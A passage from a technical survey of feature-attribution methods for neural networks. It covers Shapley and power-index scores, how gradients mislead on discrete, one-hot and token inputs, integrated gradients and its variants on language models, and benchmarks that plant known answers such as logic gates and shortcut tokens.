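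*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further properties that a game should have, one of which is that the scores should not depend on the numbers used to code the classes. A game based on expected outputs lacks this property, because a classifier with the classes "low", "medium" and "high" gets different Shapley values if the programmer codes them as 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2. A game based on sufficiency doesn't use these numbers, since it depends only on whether the decision stays the same.

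One drawback of the repair is that sufficiency values are never negative, so they no longer show that the applicant (1, 1, 1) got a loan despite a debt. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also notes that its proposed functions are at least as hard to compute as the usual one.

The requirement that irrelevant inputs get zero does not determine the other scores either. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead scores inputs with power indices calculated from the minimal sufficient sets. The Holler–Packel index is based on how many of these sets contain an input, so all three inputs tie for the applicant (1, 1, 0). The Deegan–Packel index gives each set equal credit and splits it equally among the set's members, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The paper rules out the Shapley value for this purpose because its formula uses sets other than the minimal ones. In the sufficiency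 game, however, the minimal sets determine which other sets are sufficient, so the formula needs no more information about the classifier.

Choosing between these indices means deciding whether an input should get more credit for belonging to a small set or to many sets. All of them measure relevance rather than sensitivity. With three bits at (1, 1, 1), every input has a sufficiency value of 1/3 for both AND and majority, but flipping any one bit changes only the output of AND.

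## Why can a gradient mislead when the inputs are discrete?

Flipping a bit or searching for a sufficient set runs the classifier only on allowed inputs. A gradient also depends on how the score behaves between allowed inputs, where there are no training or test examples.

Let f be a network's score for an input made of bits, and let c be any number. Adding c·x1(1 − x1) to f doesn't change the score when x1 is 0 or 1, because one of the factors is zero. But the derivative of the added term is c(1 − 2x1), which is c at x1 = 0 and −c at x1 = 1. The altered network therefore has the same score on every possible input, the same test accuracy and the same sufficient sets, but its derivative with respect to x1 can be any number. Adding one such term for each bit can produce any chosen gradient at a given input. If c can vary with the input, these terms can produce any chosen gradients at all inputs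 simultaneously. A ReLU network cannot compute x1(1 − x1) exactly, but it can compute x1 − 2r(x1 − 1/2), where r(z) = max(0, z), which has the same values and slopes at 0 and 1.

Discrete data alone therefore do not determine the gradient. A trained network's gradient also depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm.

The lender's network, F(x) = 1 − r(x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1)), shows the effect without any tampering. The applicant (1, 0, 0) has an income, no collateral and no unpaid debt, and gets the loan, but would be refused with an unpaid debt. At this input, both ReLU units receive exactly 0, where the slope of r jumps from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Standard software such as PyTorch uses a slope of 0 at this point, so it reports a gradient of (0, 0, 0), which doesn't show that the debt matters. Using 1 instead would give (1, 1, −1), which flags the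 debt but also flags income and collateral, although flipping either of them alone would leave the output unchanged.

The table compares F with the lender's rule written as a polynomial, 1 − x3 + x1x2x3.

| Applicant | Reported gradient of F | Gradient of 1 − x3 + x1x2x3 | Inputs that change the decision when flipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | x3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | x3 |
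| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | x3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | x1, x3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | x3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | x2, x3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | none |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | x1, x2 |

The reported gradient of F finds three of the ten sensitive inputs in the last column, while the gradient of the polynomial finds all ten and no others. The problem does not depend on the corners either. Let u = x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1). The network 1 − r(2u − 1/2) + r(2u − 3/2) makes the same eight decisions, but it is flat around each applicant, so its true gradient is zero at all eight.

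Gradients may still be useful in practice. Training doesn't usually add large bumps between the allowed inputs for no reason, and if a network's output changes fairly evenly from one allowed value to the next, its derivatives will be informative. But whether the output changes this way depends on the particular network, and a user can't confirm it by checking the network's accuracy.

### When the derivative is exact

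For the polynomial in the table, the derivative gives the exact effect of flipping an input from 0 to 1, because the polynomial is linear in each input separately. With the other inputs fixed, it has the form a + b·xi, where a and b don't depend on xi. Its derivative with respect to xi is b, which is also the difference between its values at xi = 1 and xi = 0.

This only works for one flip at a time. At (1, 1, 0) the polynomial's gradient is zero, correctly, since no single flip changes the decision. But losing the income and acquiring a debt together does change it. To predict the effect of flipping two inputs, we have to add a mixed term, which is the second derivative with respect to both inputs multiplied by the two changes. Here the second derivative with respect to x1 and x3 is x2, which is 1, and the changes are −1 and +1. The mixed term is therefore −1, which equals the drop from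 approval to refusal.

Asai (2026), in *From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming*, uses the same principle for several older models of biological sequences. One of them, the hidden Markov model, treats a sequence as the product of a chain of hidden states, each of which emits one letter. The model computes the total probability Z of a sequence by adding up the probabilities of all possible chains. Every chain emits the letter at position i exactly once, so each term of the sum contains exactly one emission probability for that position. Z is therefore linear in these probabilities as a group, and replacing the letter changes Z by exactly

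ΔZ = Σ ∂Z/∂eₛ × [eₛ(new letter) − eₛ(old letter)]

where the sum runs over the hidden states s, and eₛ is the probability that state s emits the letter. One forward and one backward calculation provide the derivatives for every position, after which each possible substitution takes only a short sum. When Asai compared the results with a full recalculation, they differed only by rounding errors.

The gradient's prediction is no longer exact when a single letter affects several factors that the model multiplies together. In the simplest case, Z = ρ², changing ρ by Δ changes Z by 2ρΔ + Δ², but the derivative predicts only 2ρΔ. Standard models of RNA folding have this problem because one letter can alter several overlapping energy terms and the context in which neighbouring terms apply. Calculating the effect of a mutation then requires reassembling all the affected parts with the new letter.

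Asai also measured two other failures. The first occurs when two letters change together and the calculation leaves out the mixed term. In one hidden Markov model, the resulting error reached 0.96 times the original Z. The second occurs when taking the logarithm, because log Z is not linear even when Z is. The first-order estimate of the change in log Z was off by up to 0.58, or a factor of about 1.8 in Z. The second failure also matters for neural classifiers, which often report log-probabilities. However, a network's hidden nonlinear units usually make its score nonlinear in each input even before the logarithm is taken.

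### DNA and the simplex

With one-hot encoding, the data leave another part of the gradient undetermined. The four numbers that encode a DNA letter, xA, xC, xG and xT, always sum to 1. Adding c(xA + xC + xG + xT − 1) to a network's score therefore does not change the score of any real sequence, but it adds c to all four derivatives at that position.

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) describes this geometrically. The non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1 form a simplex, which for four letters is a solid tetrahedron lying in a three-dimensional plane within four-dimensional space. The gradient at each position has a component along this plane and a component perpendicular to it. All the data lie on the plane, so training doesn't constrain the network's behavior off it, and the paper treats the perpendicular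 component as noise.

Removing this component takes one line of code. The vector n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) has length 1 and is perpendicular to the plane. If G is the gradient at one position, its component along n is (G·n)n, all four entries of which equal the mean μ of the four derivatives. The corrected gradient is therefore

G − (G·n)n = (GA − μ, GC − μ, GG − μ, GT − μ).

Suppose the sequence has an A at some position and the derivatives there for A, C, G and T are 2.5, 2, 2 and 1.5. A saliency map that plots the derivative for the letter present would show 2.5. Subtracting the mean of 2 leaves a corrected value of only 0.5, and the uncorrected gradient points about 80° away from the simplex. The correction doesn't affect first-order predictions of what a mutation would do. Replacing A with C lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the mean cancels and the predicted change is GC − GA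 = −0.5. The raw value of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any possible mutation, but the corrected value is the average predicted loss if a letter drawn at random from all four replaced the A.

To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. Each positive sequence contained three to five short patterns, or motifs, drawn from ten that represent the binding preferences of five proteins. The negative sequences contained motifs from a larger pool. The researchers used a shallow and a deep convolutional network, each with either ReLU or exponential units in the first layer, and trained each version 50 times from different random starting weights. Because they had inserted the motifs themselves, they could compare each attribution map with the true motif positions. The correction consistently improved the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated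 gradients and expected gradients on several measures of similarity to those positions.

They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. The angles clustered around zero, so the networks' behaviour mostly followed the simplex, but large angles were common in every map. The values in the last column are calculated from these angles using trigonometry.

| Angle from the simplex | Share of positions with a larger angle | Share of the gradient's squared length that is off the simplex at this angle |
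|---|---|---|
| 30° | about 20–40% | 25% |
| 45° | about 10–20% | 50% |
| 60° | about 5–15% | 75% |

Networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA gave similar results. The correction also helped more at positions with larger angles, improving the scores at true motif positions and shrinking the spurious scores elsewhere. Larger initial weights led to larger off-simplex components, which fits the explanation, since training does little to remove a random component that doesn't affect the network's predictions.

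Majdandzic and colleagues applied the correction to several other genomic networks, including one that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible in 161 types of cells and tissues. They didn't fully know the right answers for these networks, so they mostly judged by eye whether the maps looked more like known motifs. They rarely saw a map get worse and recommend always using the correction, but they warn that it is not a complete fix. It changes little in some cases, because many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores.

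The correction also doesn't solve the x(1 − x) problem. Real sequences occupy only the simplex's four corners, although Majdandzic and colleagues describe the component along the simplex as supported by data. Adding c·xA(1 − xA) to the score doesn't change it at the corners, but at a position with an A, it shifts the corrected gradient by −3c/4 for A and c/4 for each other letter. The improvement on artificial data suggests that the networks behaved reasonably between the corners, but the training data didn't constrain them there.

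### Trying every mutation

In silico mutagenesis, the one-at-a-time test applied to DNA, avoids both problems. It replaces each letter of a sequence with each of the other three and records how the score changes. Every altered sequence is still valid, so the classifier's behaviour off the simplex or between its corners doesn't affect the result. However, a 200-letter sequence has 600 single mutants, each of which needs a forward pass, whereas a single backward pass produces the whole gradient.

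*Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) also used exhaustive mutation to check attribution methods on real sequences. The network takes 203 letters of human DNA and predicts whether a cell would start making a protein at the letters ATG in positions 61 to 63. For 1,195 sequences that the network correctly classified as start sites, the study made every possible single-letter change at the 200 positions outside the ATG. Of the resulting 717,000 mutants, 18,682 (about 2.6%) changed the network's decision.

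Many of these changes made biological sense. Near the start site, the most influential mutations were at positions −3 and +4, which biologists already knew to be the most important in the surrounding pattern, called the Kozak sequence. Going by the published success rates, a little over a third of the decision-changing mutations created a stop codon, three letters that mark the end of the protein.

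Ozbulak and colleagues then computed attributions for each of the 18,682 mutants and checked whether the highest-scoring position fell in the mutated codon. For mutations within the Kozak sequence, they accepted any position in that sequence. Besides methods covered earlier, they tested guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which change how the backward pass treats ReLUs, and Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP, which approximate Shapley values.

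| Method | All decision-changing mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start site |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Deconvolution | 27.8% | 60.2% | 1.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

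The best methods almost always found a new stop codon but nearly always missed the other mutations after the start site. A position chosen at random would fall in the right codon about 1.5% of the time, so a success rate of 3% is not much better than guessing. Ozbulak and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possibility is that a stop codon gives the network a strong, concentrated signal, whereas the other mutations slightly weaken evidence spread over many letters in a sequence that was already close to the threshold.

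In this test, the mutated position is certainly a sensitive input of the mutant, because reversing the mutation restores the original decision. But other single changes might restore it too, and a method that ranked one of those first would count as wrong even though it had found a sensitive input. The test also did not include the plain gradient. Even so, someone who relied on the top-scoring position to find a harmful mutation would have missed more than half of them with any of the seven methods, while trying every mutation finds them all by definition.

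### Estimating the effect of replacing a word

Exhaustive testing is much less practical for text. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of 100 tokens has about five million variants that differ in a single token. The gradient offers a cheap estimate for all of them at once. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of a possible replacement, then

f(after replacement) − f(before) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇f

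where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. This is the same calculation as GC − GA for DNA. Once the gradient is known, each candidate word needs only a dot product.

The estimate is reliable if the score is nearly linear between the two embeddings, but the embeddings may be far apart, and language models contain many nonlinear operations. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, where Q = 4X is multiplied by K = 5X. When X is 3, the product QK is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to 0 lowers it by 180. But the gradient with respect to X is 120, which predicts a drop of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value. This is the same failure as in Asai's Z = ρ², and it is relevant to language models because they multiply quantities computed from the same tokens.

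Some attribution methods avoid choosing a replacement by measuring only the length of the gradient at each token. That length is the rate of change in the steepest direction, but there may be no word in that direction. Subtracting a mean cannot fix this, because a language model usually has many more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the embeddings don't generally lie in a single plane onto which the gradient could be projected.

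### Paths between words

The straight line that integrated gradients follow runs through the region that the data leave undetermined. Take the earlier comparison of (1, 1, 0) with the baseline (0, 0, 1), which gave attributions of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Adding c·x1(1 − x1)x2 to F leaves its value unchanged for all eight applicants. Along the line, however, it contributes

∫₀¹ c(1 − 2t)t dt = −c/6 to x1, and ∫₀¹ ct(1 − t) dt = c/6 to x2.

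With c = 1 the attributions become 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and with c = −1 they become 1/3, 0 and 2/3. Completeness holds in both cases because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. Leave-one-out and Shapley values computed from allowed inputs don't change with c.

In text, almost no point on the line between two embeddings is the embedding of a word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants of integrated gradients meant to deal with this.

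Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients replace the straight line with a bent path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. The method keeps completeness, but it has to search the embedding space for suitable words, which takes a lot of computation. Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly for this reason, and partly because Sanyal and Ren's results showed no consistent improvement with RoBERTa, the language model used in that comparison. Even if a point is near a real word at every position, it may be far from any sentence a person would write.

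Sequential integrated gradients treat each word separately. The method keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and integrates from a mask token, a special token that stands for a hidden word, to the word in question. This keeps the context realistic, but requires a new path for each word, and the attributions no longer sum to the difference between the sentence and a single baseline. Adding up one word's scores over its embedding dimensions gives a surprisingly simple result. Only that word moves along the path, so by completeness the sum is exactly

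f(sentence) − f(sentence with that word masked).

This score is leave-one-out with a mask token. Two forward passes would give the same number without integration, and the points between the embeddings don't affect it. Like leave-one-out, the score can therefore understate a word's importance when other words can substitute for it.

### Integrated gradients on large language models

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens along the straight path in a modern language model. In one example, Llama 3.2 predicts that the subject of a sentence is a "liberal", and the plain gradient points mainly to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a baseline of all-zero embeddings instead give large scores to the first few tokens.

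To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient at points along the path. Near the baseline, where the embeddings were about 1% of their full size, the gradient was very large and fell almost entirely on the earliest tokens. Influence decayed roughly exponentially through the text. They attribute this to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of content. At intermediate points, the gradient was often highest for words like "and". Most of the total therefore came from the part of the path that resembled no real text.

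Their benchmark results are more mixed than their conclusion that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models. They had six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of a German-to-English translation. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients did worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, sometimes by a wide margin. The two were practically tied in five, and in the remaining one, Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients did better than every other method.

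The comparison also depended on the choice of replacement. When the researchers used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, integrated gradients were still clearly worse on the Llama models but no longer worse on the Gemma models. The setup may also have understated how well the method can perform. Liu and colleagues used 20 points along the path, the lowest number in the range of 20 to 1,000 that Aghababaei and colleagues give for this type of model. They also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector rather than the sum of its entries, so the scores lost their sign and no longer satisfied completeness. The diagnosis of what happens near the zero baseline is convincing, but the claim about overall performance should be limited to some models.

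Jacobian Scopes, the methods that Liu and colleagues propose, use only the gradient at the actual text. Semantic Scope measures how strongly each token's embedding can affect the score of one chosen output word. Fisher Scope does the same for the direction that most changes the whole distribution of predicted words, and Temperature Scope for the model's confidence. In ten of the twelve combinations, the best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant but often small margin. For instance, on the story passages with the smallest Llama model, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, gradient times input −1.28, and random deletion −0.26, where lower is better.

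The gap between all these methods and random deletion is good evidence that gradients contain information about which tokens matter to language models. It doesn't show that the gradient predicts the effect of any particular replacement, because the test deletes groups of tokens and measures only whether the score falls.

### Training the baseline

Another possible remedy for the trouble near the zero baseline is to train the model on inputs with missing words, so that "no information here" becomes an allowed value. The lender could train the network on some forms with blank fields, then compare an applicant's form with a blank one.

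In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients on Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs. The model learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During training, the share of masked tokens varies between none and all, so the model learns to handle both a single mask and a fully masked passage. They argue that an ordinary model, which learns only to predict the next token, has no comparable baseline because it never learns to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

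The genomic network that Ozbulak and colleagues tested was trained in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Some DNA letters were replaced with all-zero vectors during training to improve accuracy, which also exposed the network to sequences with missing letters. A zero baseline is therefore more defensible for this network than for one trained only on complete sequences.

A trained baseline makes the comparison between the two ends of the path meaningful, and it makes leave-one-out with a mask token a fair test of what the model does without a word. But training uses either the mask's embedding or a word's embedding, never a mixture of the two, so the points between the ends are still outside the training data, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states on which the model was trained. The way integrated gradients divide the total among the words may therefore not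 be meaningful. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the concepts the model represents internally, so they don't measure how much the new baseline improves the input attributions.

### Correcting gradients for interactions

Gradients can also vanish inside a language model because parts of it compensate for one another. Edin and colleagues found this in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Attention gives each token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 with a function called softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. If the weights are s, the values V and the output o, the derivative of o with respect to the score of token j is

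∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(Vⱼ − o).

Suppose three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and its derivative with respect to each attention score is zero. Removing either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes the gradient small whenever the tokens with substantial weights contribute almost equally to the output. They found it in every text they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per text, depending on the model and dataset.

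Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass to estimate what would happen if interacting parts changed together:

- It calculates the softmax derivative at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. If the scores are 0, 0 and −6 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the derivative for the first score is about 0.0006. Doubling the temperature raises it to about 0.006, so the token no longer seems irrelevant.
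- It divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. This turns the mistaken estimate of 360 in the earlier example into the correct 180.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. This operation rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size, so when one contribution shrinks, the others grow to compensate.

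The method scores the words of a text by multiplying the modified gradient by the difference between each token's embedding and that of a blank space. This gives a corrected first-order estimate of the effect of replacing the token with a space.

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with five other gradient-based methods on seven language models and six datasets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is high if removing the top-scoring tokens changes the output a lot. When the smallest Llama model answered questions about short passages, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.66 for AttnLRP (a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention) and 0.69 for GIM. GIM had the best results for most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP had the best for several. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, integrated gradients had slightly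 higher comprehensiveness than GIM on two fact-checking datasets and one dataset of tweets.

For attributing outputs to words, most of the gain came from correcting products and normalisation. The higher softmax temperature, used to counter self-repair, contributed little. In the Llama example, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the higher temperature, to 0.45 without the division by two, and to 0.36 when the normalisation factor was allowed to vary.

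Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections are crude. Dividing by two is right only if both factors depend on the input to the same degree, and the temperature adjustment assumes that changing the text always affects all the interacting attention scores. They also point out that whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect depends on the question. If a user wants to know what would happen if one of two redundant words were removed, the near-zero gradient is the right answer, and the corrected score would overstate the word's effect.

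## Do the scores find the right inputs when the answer is known?

If deleting the top-scoring words changes a model's output, the model relied on those words, but the scoring method may still have missed others that mattered just as much. To check for omissions, researchers need classifiers whose deciding inputs they already know. They can train a network on a rule they chose, or plant a clue in real data and confirm that the network relies on it. For some classifiers, a solver can compute the deciding inputs.

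### Logic gates

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) generated the data for *Saliency Methods are Encoders* from small logical formulas. In the simplest setting, each example has eight bits. Two feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an XOR gate, and the last two have no effect on the class. A final gate, either AND, OR or XOR depending on the dataset, combines the three results. XOR here means that exactly one input is 1. This differs from the usual rule, that an odd number of inputs are 1, only when a gate has more than two inputs.

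Many methods gave the two idle bits scores above zero, even though these inputs are irrelevant, and the scores varied a lot between examples. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore compare each needed input with the highest-scoring idle input in the same example, and count a failure if the needed input scores lower. All inputs to an AND gate are needed when it outputs 1, but a single 1 is enough for an OR gate to output 1, so in that case they expect a method to mark at least one of the 1s as relevant.

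They trained small convolutional networks and small transformers (the architecture behind current language models), and held back 10–20% of the possible inputs for testing. Their main results come from networks that classified every test example correctly. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended the study from 9 datasets and 12 methods to 21 datasets and 14 methods. The added datasets are simpler: each has either one gate, or two gates of the same kind joined by a final gate.

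The table gives the average results of the larger study, with the two classes weighted equally. Grad-CAM and its variants use the activity of a late layer of the network. Feature permutation replaces an input's value with its value in other examples. SHAP-IQ extends Shapley values to groups of inputs. Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers.

| Method | Examples with a needed input below an idle one | Relevant inputs that score below an idle one |
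|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Deconvolution | 31.9% | 25.1% |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% | 26.1% |
| Rollout | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Feature permutation | 35.1% | 27.6% |
| LRP for transformers | 35.9% | 29.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| LRP | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| Attention weights | 48.1% | 42.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.4% | 42.3% |
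| SHAP-IQ | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| LRP for transformers, with a summary token | 53.0% | 43.9% |

A random ranking would put two needed inputs above two idle ones only one time in six, so the best methods clearly do better than guessing. But a random ranking fails less often when several inputs can substitute for one another, so methods that fail about half the time may do little better than chance on those examples. Even integrated gradients failed on about one example in four, though the networks had mastered the tasks.

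All the methods had trouble with XOR. Many failed more often when several inputs were needed together than when any one of several was enough, although Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ tended to do the opposite. Schwenke and Atzmueller ranked the methods from 1 to 14 for each combination of gates. These rankings also include measures other than the yardstick test, such as how well the scores work as weights in a simple classifier.

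| Gates in the data | Best average rank | Second best | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | integrated gradients, 4.50 | SHAP-IQ, 5.75 | 4.50 |
| OR | rollout, 3.75 | integrated gradients, 5.06 | 5.06 |
| XOR | feature permutation, 3.50 | integrated gradients, 4.75 | 4.75 |
| AND and OR | integrated gradients, 2.44 | Kernel SHAP, 3.94 | 2.44 |
| AND and XOR | attention weights, 3.81 | DeepLIFT, 5.06 | 7.00 |
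| OR and XOR | attention weights, 5.13 | rollout, 5.19 | 5.81 |
| All three | attention weights, 3.38 | rollout, 5.63 | 7.13 |

The XOR result fits the theory, because testing one input at a time works well for two-input XOR gates, and feature permutation is the closest of these 14 methods to doing that. It's harder to say why one method beats another on the other gates, and the ranking changes too much between rows for an overall winner to mean much. Rollout and attention weights apply only to transformers, so the rankings partly compare results from different networks.

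### Information in the gaps

The word "encoders" in the 2024 paper's title refers to another result. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring idle input, then trained a new network on the remaining inputs. They compared its accuracy with that of the logical rule applied to the visible inputs. If the method had kept the right inputs, the rule should have done about as well as the network.

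The new networks did much better than the rule allowed. In the larger study, the average gap ranged from 22 percentage points for integrated gradients to 54 for Grad-CAM++. Some of the gap came from informed guessing, since an AND gate with two masked inputs probably outputs 0. After accounting for such guesses, the gap was still between 4 and 21 points.

The remaining information may have come from the pattern of masks. Suppose a method gives x1 a low score whenever the class is 1 and a high score whenever it is 0. A network trained on the masked examples can then predict the class just from whether x1 is masked. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that the new network sometimes assigned different classes to examples that, after masking, differed only in their idle inputs.

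This is a problem for remove and retrain, a popular way of testing attributions. Researchers usually delete the highest-scoring inputs and check how far a new network's accuracy falls. Schwenke and Atzmueller instead deleted the low-scoring inputs and checked whether a new network could still do the task. If it can, the attribution method may have kept the right inputs, or the network may have inferred the class from the gaps.

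The main weakness of the logic-gate studies is that the known rule determines the correct decision but not exactly how the network's score behaves. A network can classify every example correctly even if its score changes slightly with an idle bit. The yardstick test may penalise a method for correctly reporting that change, because the bit doesn't affect the decision. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this problem and suspect that it explains the disappointing results for Kernel SHAP.

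Another design choice makes the methods look better than they are. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of handling negative scores (keeping them, setting them to zero, or taking their absolute values) and used whichever gave each method the fewest failures. Integrated gradients did best with absolute values, and Kernel SHAP with negative scores set to zero. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't choose this way. The studies also left out the plain gradient, the most surprising method in tests on text.

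### Planted words

With real text, nobody knows in advance which words a network uses, and the methods can disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the network relies on famous names couldn't tell from these scores whether it does.

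Their solution was to plant the answer. They used sentences from film reviews, full reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each dataset they added 20% more examples, made by inserting invented tokens into existing texts. The tokens alone determined the label of each new example, in one of these ways:

- **Single token:** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a further special token is also present.
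- **Ordered pair:** the class is 0 if #0 comes before #1, and 1 if the order is reversed.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so a network couldn't succeed by detecting only one.

They confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On new texts with planted tokens, every network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in these texts predicted the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

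Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. They checked the top token for a single-token shortcut and the top two for a two-token shortcut. They tested BERT, an early transformer language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence. The table averages their results over the three datasets.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
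|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients use a mask token as the baseline for BERT and a zero vector for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

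The length of the gradient did very well on BERT. There was little theoretical reason to expect this, because the length has no sign and describes a direction in which there may be no word. On the LSTM, it was the worst of the four methods. Its precision on the two-token shortcuts was about 0.5, which is what a method would get by always finding one token and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip layers, may make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

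Small differences in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT and the short reviews, replacing the length of the gradient with the average of its entries lowered single-token precision from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. According to Bastings and colleagues, using the average explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted tokens in the same reviews only 12–13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT and full reviews, changing the baseline from zero to the mask token raised single-token precision from 0.59 to 0.99. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

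The planted tokens may not always be the right answer, because a token can be sufficient for a decision without the decision being sensitive to it. If a glowing review contains a planted token that means "positive", for example, the network could still call the review positive without that token. To address this, Bastings and colleagues also used test texts in which the planted tokens always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. The high accuracy on new texts is strong evidence that the tokens usually fix the decision, though it doesn't prove that they are sufficient in every possible text.

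The invented tokens have no other meaning, so they may be easier to find than a natural shortcut such as "3 out of 10", which other researchers had found in the same full reviews. Bastings and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The ranking of methods changed so much between BERT and the LSTM that these 2021 results are a poor guide to today's much larger language models. Liu and colleagues and Edin and colleagues made more recent comparisons on Llama and Gemma models, but they measured what happened when they removed tokens and had no planted answers to compare with the scores.

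### Letters and boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes a similar test for images. Each image is 64 pixels wide with a black background, and may contain the letter A or B, a large white box and a small white box, in random positions. In the two simple tasks, the class depends on one object, such as the letter. In one complex task, the class is 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one box determines which of the other objects the class depends on.

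Kim and colleagues trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on each task. They checked that the accuracy held for every combination of objects, which makes it hard for a network to succeed by a rule other than the intended one. They then measured how much of the total attribution fell on the objects the intended rule uses, and counted more than half as a success.

On the simple tasks, most methods passed on average, including integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Even the better methods readily shifted some attribution from the relevant object to an irrelevant one when both were in the image, although the network's decision didn't depend on the irrelevant one. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects in both simple tasks.

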